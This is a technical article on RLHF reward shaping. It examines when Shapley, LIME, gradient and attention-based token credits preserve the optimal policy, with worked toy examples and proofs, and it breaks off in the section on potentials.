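# When additive reward attributions preserve the optimal policy: conditions and counterexamples

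## Rewards, token-level credit and the claim that the optimum is unchanged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons. They then train the language model by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is one number for the whole response, so it doesn't show how much each word or sentence contributed.

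Attribution methods come from a different field, the study of why a trained model gave a particular output. They divide that output among the parts of the input. SHAP is probably the most familiar of them. Since 2024, several research groups have used attribution to split a reward model's score into credits for single tokens (the words or word fragments in which language models write) and trained the language model on those credits. They also claim that a policy that is best under the split-up reward is still best under the original score. This is true under some conditions and false under others, and the conditions are easy to confuse.

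### Text generation as a decision process

The guarantee concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines one for text. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix deterministically, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The episode ends at an end-of-text marker or at a maximum length.

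If a prompt asks about fruit and the response is "I like apples", the states are the prompt, the prompt plus "I", the prompt plus "I like", and the finished text, ignoring the end-of-text marker. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the latest token alone would not work as a state, because it leaves out the history. Since each state includes the whole history, two responses that differ in one token never share a state from that token on. The states for any one prompt therefore form a tree, with only one path to each state.

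A policy gives the probability of each next token in each state, so a language model is a policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In the plainest version of RLHF every step earns 0 except the last, which earns the reward model's score. If "I like apples" scores 2.1, its three tokens earn 0, 0 and 2.1. The return is the sum of all rewards in one episode, here 2.1, and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected return as large as possible:

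J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], where the tokens come from the policy π.

(Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. Work on text usually sets γ = 1, so that a point of reward counts the same whenever it arrives.)

The definition ranks policies only by expected total reward. The ranking does not depend on how soon rewards arrive within a response or how easily a training run could find the policy. So "the optimal policy is unchanged" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because it would remain true even if training got faster, slower or stuck.

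Most RLHF training also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. At each step the token yₜ costs

β · log( π(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix) ),

where β sets how heavily the cost weighs. Summed over a response and averaged over the responses that the policy generates, this comes to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Cao and colleagues used β = 0.2 in two of their three tasks and 0.05 in the other.

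The penalty changes which policy is optimal. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with scores 2.1 and 1.1, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the better response. With a penalty of weight β, it favours that response by odds of e^(1/β) to 1. For β = 0.2 the odds are about 148 to 1, a probability of 0.993, and for β = 1 they are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. The optimum therefore depends on how far apart the scores are relative to β, as well as on which response scores higher.

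The penalty gives every token its own reward, so strictly speaking the signal is no longer zero before the end. But this part of the reward only constrains the policy, and Chan and colleagues note that it carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

### Why one final score makes learning slow

REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, makes the difficulty easy to see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its form for language models: sample a response y to a prompt x, take its score R minus a baseline b (for instance the average score for that prompt), and change the model's parameters in the direction

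(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix).

The factor in front is the same for every token. If a 200-token response scores well despite one bad sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely along with the rest. Only comparison with many other responses, some without that sentence, can correct the mistake.

A simple example shows how many responses might be needed. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its score is their sum. Any one token contributes 1 or −1 to the score, while the other 99 add noise with a standard deviation of √99, or roughly 10. Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so it takes about 100 responses even to bring the noise down to the size of one token's effect. If each token's value were given separately, one response would be enough. Real scores are not sums of independent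 token values, which causes most of the problems with token-level credit.

Newer algorithms reduce the problem but don't remove it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the eventual return from each prefix. This gives different tokens different updates, but the network must learn its predictions from the same final scores. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the additional network. It samples several responses to one prompt and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its score with the group average. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, object that GRPO then applies this one advantage to every token in the response, which is the same problem REINFORCE has. Cao and colleagues say that such sparse rewards usually lead to slow convergence, noisy gradients and unstable training, and sometimes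 to a worse final policy.

Getting a signal for each part of a response directly requires money or computation. People can grade sentences or reasoning steps one at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which samples several fresh continuations from a prefix and averages their scores to estimate the prefix's value. With K continuations at each of L positions, this method generates K × L additional texts for every response. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), a larger body of work instead infers token-level rewards from judgements of whole responses.

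The version that needs the least extra computation takes the credits from the reward model itself. Chan and colleagues used attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the next internal representation in a transformer. They took the weights in the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces the score, averaged them, rescaled them over the response, and gave each token that fraction of the score. The reward model computes these weights anyway, hence the "for free" in the paper's title. More recent work has tried other internal signals, such as gradients in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026).

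Attention weights are never negative, so using them to assign credit gives every token in a response credit of the same sign as the score, and a clumsy phrase in a good response still earns a reward. Cao and colleagues also found that attention put much of the credit on the closing punctuation mark in one of their examples. The restriction on sign is part of the reason for turning to SHAP and related methods, which can give a token negative credit.

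### Additive attribution and the Shapley value

An additive attribution approximates a complicated model, near one particular input, by a sum. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ.

z′ is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per token. A 1 keeps the token and a 0 masks it, for example by replacing it with a blank. φᵢ is the credit of token i, and φ₀ is the base value, the score when every token is masked. g(z′) should approximate the reward model's score for the masked text. LIME, another method in this family, fits the φᵢ by weighted regression on many masked copies of the input. SHAP chooses them to equal or estimate Shapley values.

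The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. Let N be the set of n tokens, and let v(S) be the score of the text when only the tokens in the set S are visible. The credit of token i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in score when token i joins the tokens in S. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that φᵢ is an average over all n! orders in which the tokens could be revealed one at a time. The quantity averaged is the change in score when token i appears. These orders don't depend on the order of the text, so the last word of a sentence comes before the first in half of them.

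Koo and colleagues give a toy example in an appendix, with invented scores for "I like apples" under every possible mask. The table below adds a last column for g(z′), calculated from the Shapley values that follow.

| Visible words | Score | g(z′) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.3 | 0.317 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.617 |
| apples | 1.2 | 1.167 |
| I, like | 0.9 | 0.933 |
| I, apples | 1.3 | 1.483 |
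| like, apples | 1.7 | 1.783 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With three tokens there are six orders. "I" comes first in two of them, comes second after "like" in one, comes second after "apples" in one, and comes last in two. That gives weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and likewise for the other two words:

- "I": 0.3/3 + (0.9 − 0.5)/6 + (1.3 − 1.2)/6 + (2.1 − 1.7)/3 = 0.317
- "like": 0.5/3 + (0.9 − 0.3)/6 + (1.7 − 1.2)/6 + (2.1 − 1.3)/3 = 0.617
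- "apples": 1.2/3 + (1.3 − 0.3)/6 + (1.7 − 0.5)/6 + (2.1 − 0.9)/3 = 1.167

Before rounding, the three credits sum to exactly 2.1. (Anyone who checks this against the paper will find two intermediate lines for "I" that use differences of 0.6 − 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.7, where the table gives 1.3 − 1.2 and 2.1 − 1.7. The paper's final value of 0.32 agrees with the table.)

The last two columns match exactly only in the top and bottom rows. For "I" and "apples" together, the additive formula gives 1.483, but the score is 1.3. The words interact, and a sum of separate credits can't represent interactions, so the Shapley value spreads their effects over the credits so that the total for the complete text is correct. Agreement on the complete text is therefore no evidence that the credits of the first two words add up to the score of a half-finished response.

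During training, each token's credit becomes its reward. The rewards for "I like apples" change from 0, 0, 2.1 to 0.317, 0.617, 1.167, and the return stays at 2.1. In a real example from Cao and colleagues, the prompt is the opening of a film review and the response calls the film "deeply powerful and moving". The word "moving" received a credit of 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while some earlier parts of the response received negative credits.

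Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of tokens, which means 8 subsets for three tokens and over a million for twenty. Practical systems group tokens into phrases or sentences. Many also replace the Shapley value with the Owen value, a variant for players who already belong to groups that requires scoring far fewer subsets. Nath and colleagues reduce the number further by scoring only subsets of neighbouring segments.

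### The claim in its published forms

In this line of work, the claim that such credits are safe to train on dates from February 2024, when Chan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that redistribution by attention is "equivalent to potential-based reward shaping, ensuring that the optimal policy remains unchanged". Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of every step, leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ that depends on the state alone. The formal proposition of Chan and colleagues covers only one direction, that a policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the old one. From this they concluded that, for finding a reward-maximising policy, "there could be no downside" to their method.

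In April 2025, Koo and colleagues extended the claim from one method to all additive feature attribution methods, including LIME as well as SHAP. They assert that any reward shaping function built from such a method is potential-based. This is the broadest version of the claim among the papers here, so it is the easiest to test with a counterexample.

A month later, Cao and colleagues stated a theorem for Shapley values that a policy is optimal under their reward if and only if it is optimal under the original. They too appeal to potential-based shaping, but their proof relies on a different fact, that the two returns are equal for every complete response.

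In the revised text of their January 2026 paper, Nath and colleagues claim to assign credit to segments "while preserving the optimal policy", again through potential-based shaping. However, they redistribute the GRPO advantage inside the update rule, and a theorem about rewards does not automatically carry over to that. They also set the KL penalty to zero.

In May 2026, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) extended the claim beyond text with a method for reinforcement learning in general, where the environment may be random and an agent can succeed by luck. The method computes Shapley values from how the outcome of an episode would have changed had some of the actions been different. The reward for an action in a given state is the average credit over all episodes that pass through that state and action. Theorem 3.7 states that this redistribution preserves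 optimal policies. The credits in one episode sum to the return minus the return of a simulated alternative, so here even the total differs from the original.

Some researchers who redistribute rewards do not claim that the optimal policy stays the same. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) presents *ARES*, an attention-based method without the constraints of potential-based shaping, and acknowledges that methods which accept those constraints "can provide stronger theoretical guarantees".

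The five claims reach the same conclusion but differ in almost everything that would support it. Whether each one holds depends on three questions. The first is whether the parts add up to the original score once base values and any undistributed remainder are counted. The second is what equal totals prove about the optimal policy, if the parts do add up. The third is how the learner uses the parts, specifically whether a token's update includes the credits of later tokens or only its own.

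## Which attribution methods add up to the original score

An attribution is called additive if it consists of a base value plus one number per token, even if the sum doesn't equal the reward model's score. Whether it does depends on the attribution method.

Exact equality is a separate property, and it goes by three names. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, called it local accuracy and wrote it as

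f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where f(x) is the model's output for the complete input and M is the number of features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, called their version completeness. In that version the credits add up to the output for the input minus the output for a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. Game theorists speak of efficiency, which *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) treats as another word for completeness. Under all three names, the credits alone come to the score minus the base value. A developer who pays out only the credits therefore pays the full score only if the base value is zero.

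| Method | What the credits add up to |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley or Owen values | Score minus base value |
| Kernel SHAP | Score minus base value, if the fit enforces it |
| Shapley values sampled token by token | Score minus base value on average, with random error |
| LIME | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | Score minus the baseline's score, up to numerical error |
| Gradient times input | No fixed total, unless the model is linear |
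| Attention or softmax weights times the score | The score, if the weights sum to 1 |

### Shapley and Owen values

The Shapley total is exact because intermediate scores cancel. In the toy example "I like apples", revealing the words in the order "like", "apples", "I" raises the score from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.7, then to 2.1, so the words add 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4. Other orders divide the 2.1 differently, but the increments always add up to the last score minus the first. A word's Shapley value is its average increment over all six orders. Since the increments total 2.1 in every order, the Shapley values also total 2.1.

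This argument also holds when orders are weighted unequally, because any weighted average over orders has the same total. Owen values, which use only orders that keep each group of tokens together, therefore also add up to the original score.

Koo and colleagues make a stronger claim about them. They write that Owen values "provably produce the same solution as SHAPley values", citing a 2009 paper by López and Saboyá on the relationship between the two. Their own toy scores contradict this. Put "I" and "like" in one group and "apples" in another. Four of the six orders keep the group together, and averaging over those four gives:

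- "I": (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.30
- "like": (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5)/4 = 0.60
- "apples": (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2)/4 = 1.20

The Shapley values were 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. Grouping "like" with "apples" instead gives 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15, so Owen values also depend on the grouping. (They do coincide with Shapley values in special cases, for instance when every token is a group of its own.)

The mistake doesn't change the optimal policy, because only the sum of the credits affects it and all three sets sum to 2.1. It would matter to someone who wanted a fair division in Shapley's sense.

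Methods other than Shapley values can also add up to the original score. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: local accuracy (an exact total), missingness (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its credit doesn't fall. Another method may have an exact total but violate consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older attribution method for decision trees. They always sum to the model's output minus its expected output, but they don't average over all feature orders, and they violate consistency.

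The theorem also assumes a given value function, the rule that assigns a score to each partly masked text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the axioms leave this choice open and that the choice has consequences. For example, the value function also determines the base value.

### Estimated Shapley values

Long responses call for estimates of the Shapley values, and not every estimate keeps the total. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, keeps it by construction. It fits the additive formula to the scores of many masked texts by weighted regression, with a weight of

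(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

for a mask that leaves k of M features visible, where C(M, k) is the number of such masks. For k = 0 and k = M the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore be exact for the fully masked text and for the complete one. In practice a programmer uses those two equations to eliminate two unknowns and fits the rest. The individual credits may be rough if the regression uses few masks, but the total is right. Koo and colleagues print a different weight in their appendix, the one from the Shapley formula itself. It is finite for the fully masked text and undefined for the complete text, so nothing in a regression with those weights forces an exact fit at either end.

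The other common estimate draws orders at random. If every token's increment comes from the same random order, the increments cancel as before, and even a single order gives the exact total. But the sampling methods that Lundberg and Lee describe estimate each feature's credit separately. Suppose the draw for "I" puts it first, for a credit of 0.3, while the draws for "like" and "apples" put each of them last, for credits of 0.8 and 1.2. The credits sum to 2.3, and the residual, the original score minus this sum, is −0.2.

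Residuals from sampling error make training noisier but do not move the optimum. Each estimate is correct on average, so the total reward for "I like apples" averages 2.1 over many draws, and a policy's expected return does not change. Only the systematic part of a residual, which remains after averaging over draws, can move the optimum.

### LIME

LIME has a systematic residual because its regression fits a compromise among all the masked texts, and the complete text is only one of them. The regression uses finite weights that favour texts close to the original, and usually a penalty that keeps the formula simple. Lundberg and Lee describe the weights and penalty as heuristic choices and conclude that they break local accuracy, consistency or both.

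The size of the gap depends on how strongly the tokens interact. Fitting the formula to the eight toy scores with equal weights and no penalty (a simplification of LIME) gives credits of 0.30, 0.60 and 1.15 and a base value of −0.025. The credits sum to 2.05, but the true scores are 2.1 for the complete text and 0 for the masked text, so the residual is 0.05. With the base value included, the formula gives 2.025 for the complete text and −0.025 for the masked text, so it matches neither score.

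This error is small because the toy scores are nearly additive. Suppose instead that a ten-token answer scores 1 if every token is visible and 0 otherwise, as an exact-answer checker might score it. The same regression gives each token 1/512, so the ten credits sum to about 0.02. Shapley values would give each token 0.1, for a total of 1. LIME's actual weights would change the regression's sum, but no finite weights guarantee that it equals the original score.

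### Integrated gradients and gradient times input

Gradient methods use the derivative of the score with respect to each input, so they don't need to score many masked texts. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. A token's credit is the sum of the credits for the numbers in its embedding.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collects the gradient on the way:

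φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

By the chain rule, the sum over all i is the rate at which F changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This step requires only that F be differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of the usual neural networks.

Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, add up to the exact change in output, but that total doesn't determine how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". A learner whose objective is the total would receive 1 under either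 method.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite sum, which leaves a numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. For F(x) = x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, taking the gradient at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives a total of 1.05, while the true change is 1. With 300 steps, the total is about 1.003.

Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input (or by its distance from the baseline) takes even less computation, since it needs only one evaluation. It is exact for a linear model, up to the constant term. For other models, the total can be too low or too high. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit even though the score has risen by 1. For the square function, the total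 is too high. At x = 3 the gradient is 6, so the credit is 18, but the score is 9. Reward models are far from linear, so we should expect errors in both directions.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, uses such a gradient to approximate how much the reward would fall if a padding token replaced a given token. The approximation is the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. Even the exact drops in reward don't add up to the score, either. In the toy example, removing one word at a time from the complete text lowers the score by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 2.4.

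Wu and colleagues don't pay these numbers directly. They turn them into positive weights that sum to 1 and pay each of the N tokens

R + ω · R · (weight of the token),

where R is the reward for the whole passage and ω is 0.6 by default. They state that the token rewards sum exactly to the original reward. The formula as printed sums to (N + ω) · R, because every token receives a full R before the weighted part. A 20-token passage with R = 0.9 would earn 18.5 in total, and a 50-token passage with R = 0.5 would earn 25.3, so the longer and worse passage comes out ahead. They add a multiple of these rewards to a GRPO advantage, so the effect on training also depends on the update rule. But the stated guarantee doesn't follow from the formula.

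### Weights multiplied by the score

A much simpler way to get an exact total is to split the score using fractions that sum to 1. The attention-based credit of Chan and colleagues works this way, and it has no base value to account for.

The attributions add up to the original score only if the attention weights on the response are rescaled to sum to 1. The reward model also attends to the prompt, so the raw weights on the response sum to less than 1, and the shortfall varies between responses. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.9, and receive 50% and 80% of the attention. Without rescaling, their totals would be 0.5 and 0.72, so the worse response would get the higher total.

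Their basic formula adds the credits to the original final reward, so the total is twice the score. This doubling doesn't change the ranking of policies as long as the objective has no KL penalty. In experiments, they often weight the credits and the final reward by fractions that sum to one, which makes the total equal the score.

Koo and colleagues apply the same device to SHAP and LIME. Before training they pass the attributions through a softmax, which replaces each number φᵢ by

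exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ),

and then multiply the result by the score. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1 whatever the inputs are. The total is therefore right for SHAP, and also for LIME, whose own credits don't add up. It would be right for a list of random numbers. So in this method the properties of additive attribution do no work in preserving the total, although the general claim of Koo and colleagues rests on them. Their proof is about the raw attributions, and they train on something else. (They also mix in a share of the original reward, which keeps the total exact only if they pay that share once per response and not once per token.)

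The softmax also has a drawback, because it discards the signs of the attributions. Take a two-token response with a score of −1 and attributions of +1 and −2, where the first token raised the score and the second lowered it. The softmax gives weights of 0.953 and 0.047, and multiplying by −1 gives rewards of −0.953 and −0.047, so the helpful token gets nearly all of the penalty. With a positive score, the order is correct, but a harmful token still gets a small positive reward, as it does with attention weights.

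The sign of a score can be arbitrary. Reward models are usually trained to predict the probability that one response beats another from only the difference between their scores, so adding 2 to every score changes no prediction. It doesn't change the attributions either, because they are differences between scores. But the response above would now score +1, and its tokens would receive +0.953 and +0.047, so the helpful token would go from getting most of the penalty to getting most of the reward. In the experiments of Koo and colleagues, the average test scores were between 4.3 and 6.6, so negative scores were probably uncommon and the reversal may have done little harm.

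None of this moves the optimum, because the total was −1 before the softmax and is −1 after it.

### When the base value matters

Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients explain the difference between a score and a base value, so their credits add up to the score minus the base value. If the base value depends only on the prompt, every response to that prompt loses the same amount. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the base value.

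SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, meets this condition because its base value is the average prediction when no feature is known, a single number for the whole model. Choosing baselines at random has a similar effect in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, where the credits sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that one can read the credits as shares of the output itself.

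Text makes this harder, because masking a token usually means putting something in its place. A fully masked 10-token response consists of 10 blanks and a fully masked 200-token response of 200 blanks, and a reward model may well score the two differently. Suppose a short response scores 1.0 and a long one 0.9, with base values of 0.1 and −0.3. The credits then total

- 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the short response
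- 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2 for the long one.

Each attribution is exact, but the optimal policy now gives the worse response. The long response gets more reward because its blank version scores so badly.

Cao and colleagues define the score of the empty set as 0, so their Shapley values sum to the full score, as their proof requires. If they used a blank text's score b instead, the values would sum to the full score minus b, and the shortfall could easily go unnoticed. The empty set's score appears in a unit's Shapley value only in the term where that unit comes first, which has weight 1/n for n units. Using 0 instead of b therefore raises every unit's Shapley value by b/n, which spreads the base value evenly over the response.

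However, they evaluate partial texts by filling the gaps with spaces, and they compute the values with the SHAP package. SHAP values, as Lundberg and Lee define them, add up to the score minus the base value, which here is the blank text's score, b. The paper doesn't mention setting b to 0 in the code or adding it back afterwards. Without either step, the total for a response with score r would be r − αb, where α is the fraction of the reward that they distribute as Shapley credits (1.0 for summarisation and 0.8 in their other two tasks).

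How much that would matter depends on how much b varies. In the summarisation task the generation length was 53 tokens, which leaves little room for variation. In the instruction task responses ranged from 8 to 256 tokens, so the risk is greater there. Anyone with the reward model could check by scoring blank responses of different lengths.

Adding the original score minus the sum of the credits to the last token's reward makes the totals match. In the example above, this adds 0.1 to the last token of the short response and −0.3 to that of the long one, which restores the totals to 1.0 and 0.9. The correction works for every method in this section, including LIME and gradient times input, and needs no further calls to the reward model. But it rewards the last token even if that token contributed nothing to the score. If the attribution is poor, most of the score may end up there, which brings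 back the sparse reward that the credits were meant to replace.

### How much an uncorrected residual can cost

Suppose a developer leaves the residual in place. Let R(y) be the score of a response y and P(y) the total actually paid for it, and suppose that the residual R(y) − P(y) is never larger than δ in either direction. Then for any policy π the two expected returns also differ by at most δ:

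| E_π[R] − E_π[P] | ≤ δ.

Let π\* be optimal for the scores and π̂ optimal for the payments. Then

E_π̂[R] ≥ E_π̂[P] − δ ≥ E_π\*[P] − δ ≥ E_π\*[R] − 2δ.

The first and last steps use the inequality above, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher expected total attributed reward than π̂. So the expected score of π̂ is at most 2δ below that of the original optimum. With a KL penalty, the same proof gives this bound for expected score minus the penalty.

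The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one response scores 1 with a residual of δ, and another scores 1 − 2δ with a residual of −δ. The attributions then sum to 1 − δ for both, so a policy that always gives the worse response is optimal for the summed attributions, even though it scores exactly 2δ less than one that always gives the better response.

This bound can often be tightened, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Let w be the largest residual minus the smallest among the responses to one prompt. Shifting the total attributed reward of each of those responses by the same constant can centre the residuals on zero, so that δ = w/2 and the loss for that prompt is at most w. In the example of the short and long responses, the residuals are 0.1 and −0.3, so the bound is 0.4, compared with 0.6 without the shift. The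 actual loss is 0.1.

A developer can log the residual of every sampled response, since the score and the credits are both known. But the bound depends on the largest and smallest residuals over all possible responses, and a sample from the current policy may miss them. Training favours responses with high total credit, and among those it tends to find the ones whose total credit exceeds their score. A residual that looks small at the start of training can therefore grow as the policy learns to produce responses with more credit.

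## Why equal totals preserve the optimal policy

If the residual is zero, the bound above gives a loss of zero, so a policy that is optimal for the credits is also optimal for the scores. A direct proof is shorter and covers every policy, including suboptimal ones.

### The theorem

Suppose a developer replaces one set of rewards with another. For each prompt x there is a number c(x) such that the new rewards for any complete response y add up to

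R(x, y) + c(x),

where R(x, y) is the original return. A policy π writes y with probability π(y | x), and that probability doesn't depend on the rewards. The policy's new expected return for the prompt is

Σ_y π(y | x) · [ R(x, y) + c(x) ] = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y) + c(x),

because the probabilities sum to 1. After averaging over prompts, every policy has gained the same amount, namely the average of c(x). The difference between any two policies is what it was before, so the ranking of all policies is unchanged.

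The proof makes no use of how the total is divided. Credits may be negative or depend on words that come later, provided that they add up for every complete response. (A response that hits the maximum length also counts as complete, so its total has to be right too.)

Since the argument applies to each policy separately, it also applies within any restricted set of policies. This matters because a real language model has a fixed number of parameters and may be unable to give the best response to every prompt. Improving on some prompts may then make it worse on others, and equal totals leave these trade-offs unchanged.

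A KL penalty doesn't change the conclusion either, because the new rewards don't affect the penalty. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.1 and 1.1 and β = 0.2, adding 5 to both totals leaves the odds at 148 to 1.

Keeping the responses in the same order is not enough to preserve the optimal policy. If the totals were 2.1 and 2.0, the better response would still come first, but the odds in its favour would fall to about 1.6 to 1. Order can also be insufficient when the set of policies is restricted, even without a penalty. Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle one has an expected score of 2, which is higher than the 1.5 of a policy that picks the other two equally often. If the totals were the squares of the scores (9, 4 and 0), the second policy would have the higher expected total, at 4.5 compared with 4.

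### Return equivalence in RUDDER

Before this theorem was used on language models, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved it in *RUDDER* for tasks with delayed rewards, such as video games in which points arrive long after the moves that earned them.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues dropped this requirement but still required transitions and policies to be Markov, and called the result a sequence-Markov decision process. Its rewards can depend on anything in the episode, including actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

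Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if, in addition, each complete episode has the same expected return in both. Redistributing an episode's reward over its time steps produces a strictly return-equivalent process (Theorem A1), and the two processes have the same optimal policies (Theorem A2). The proofs are short because the definition of a redistribution already requires equal totals. The totals need only match on average, so unbiased sampling error in Shapley values does not change the optimal policies.

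When the environment is random, two rewards can give every policy the same expected return without giving every episode the same total. Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and an alternative reward gives exactly 1 for buying it. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, but any episode in which the agent buys a ticket has different totals. This can't happen for text, because one possible policy always answers a given prompt with one particular response, and its expected return is that response's total. So if every policy has the same expected return under both rewards for that prompt, every response to it must have the same total under both.

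RUDDER's definitions require exact equality, and the constant c(x) is a small extension. Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention a larger one, in which the new expected return is any strictly monotonic function of the old one. The function must be increasing, since a decreasing one reverses the ranking. It must also apply to a policy's expected return. Applying it to the score of each response can change the ranking, as the squares did above.

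### Potential-based shaping

Most of the papers on token credits appeal instead to the theorem on potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the change in that number, with a discount. In a maze, Φ might be higher the closer the agent is to the exit. If a developer instead gave a bonus for each step towards the exit and no penalty for steps away, the agent could collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. With a potential, the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way there. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit. Cycles cannot occur in text generation,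 because each new token makes the prefix longer.

The proof uses the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

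This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The equation has only one solution (given discounting, or episodes of limited length), so Q\* − Φ is the optimal action value under the new reward. Subtracting the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s doesn't change which action is best.

That last step fails if Φ also depends on the action, because different actions then lose different amounts. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that a learner using such a potential must remove it from the final action values to guarantee the original optimal policy. According to the same paper, researchers showed in 2022 that a 2015 method for converting any reward function into a potential over states, actions and times can change the optimal policy.

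Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a reward change of any other form, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Each such change has this effect in some environment, but it may be harmless in a specific one such as text generation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

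Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also applies to a potential that stays fixed during training. Token credits can change. For example, Cao and colleagues say that the ideal way to score a partial text would be to let the current policy fill the gaps, so the credits would change with the policy. The equal-totals theorem still applies at each stage of training, as long as the credits at that stage add up to the total reward.

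### Why the potential must be zero at the end

With γ = 1, the shaping terms of one episode telescope, and their sum is

Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

For text, the first state is the prompt, so Φ(first state) is a permitted constant because it is the same for every response to that prompt. The final state is the finished response, so Φ(final state) can differ between responses.

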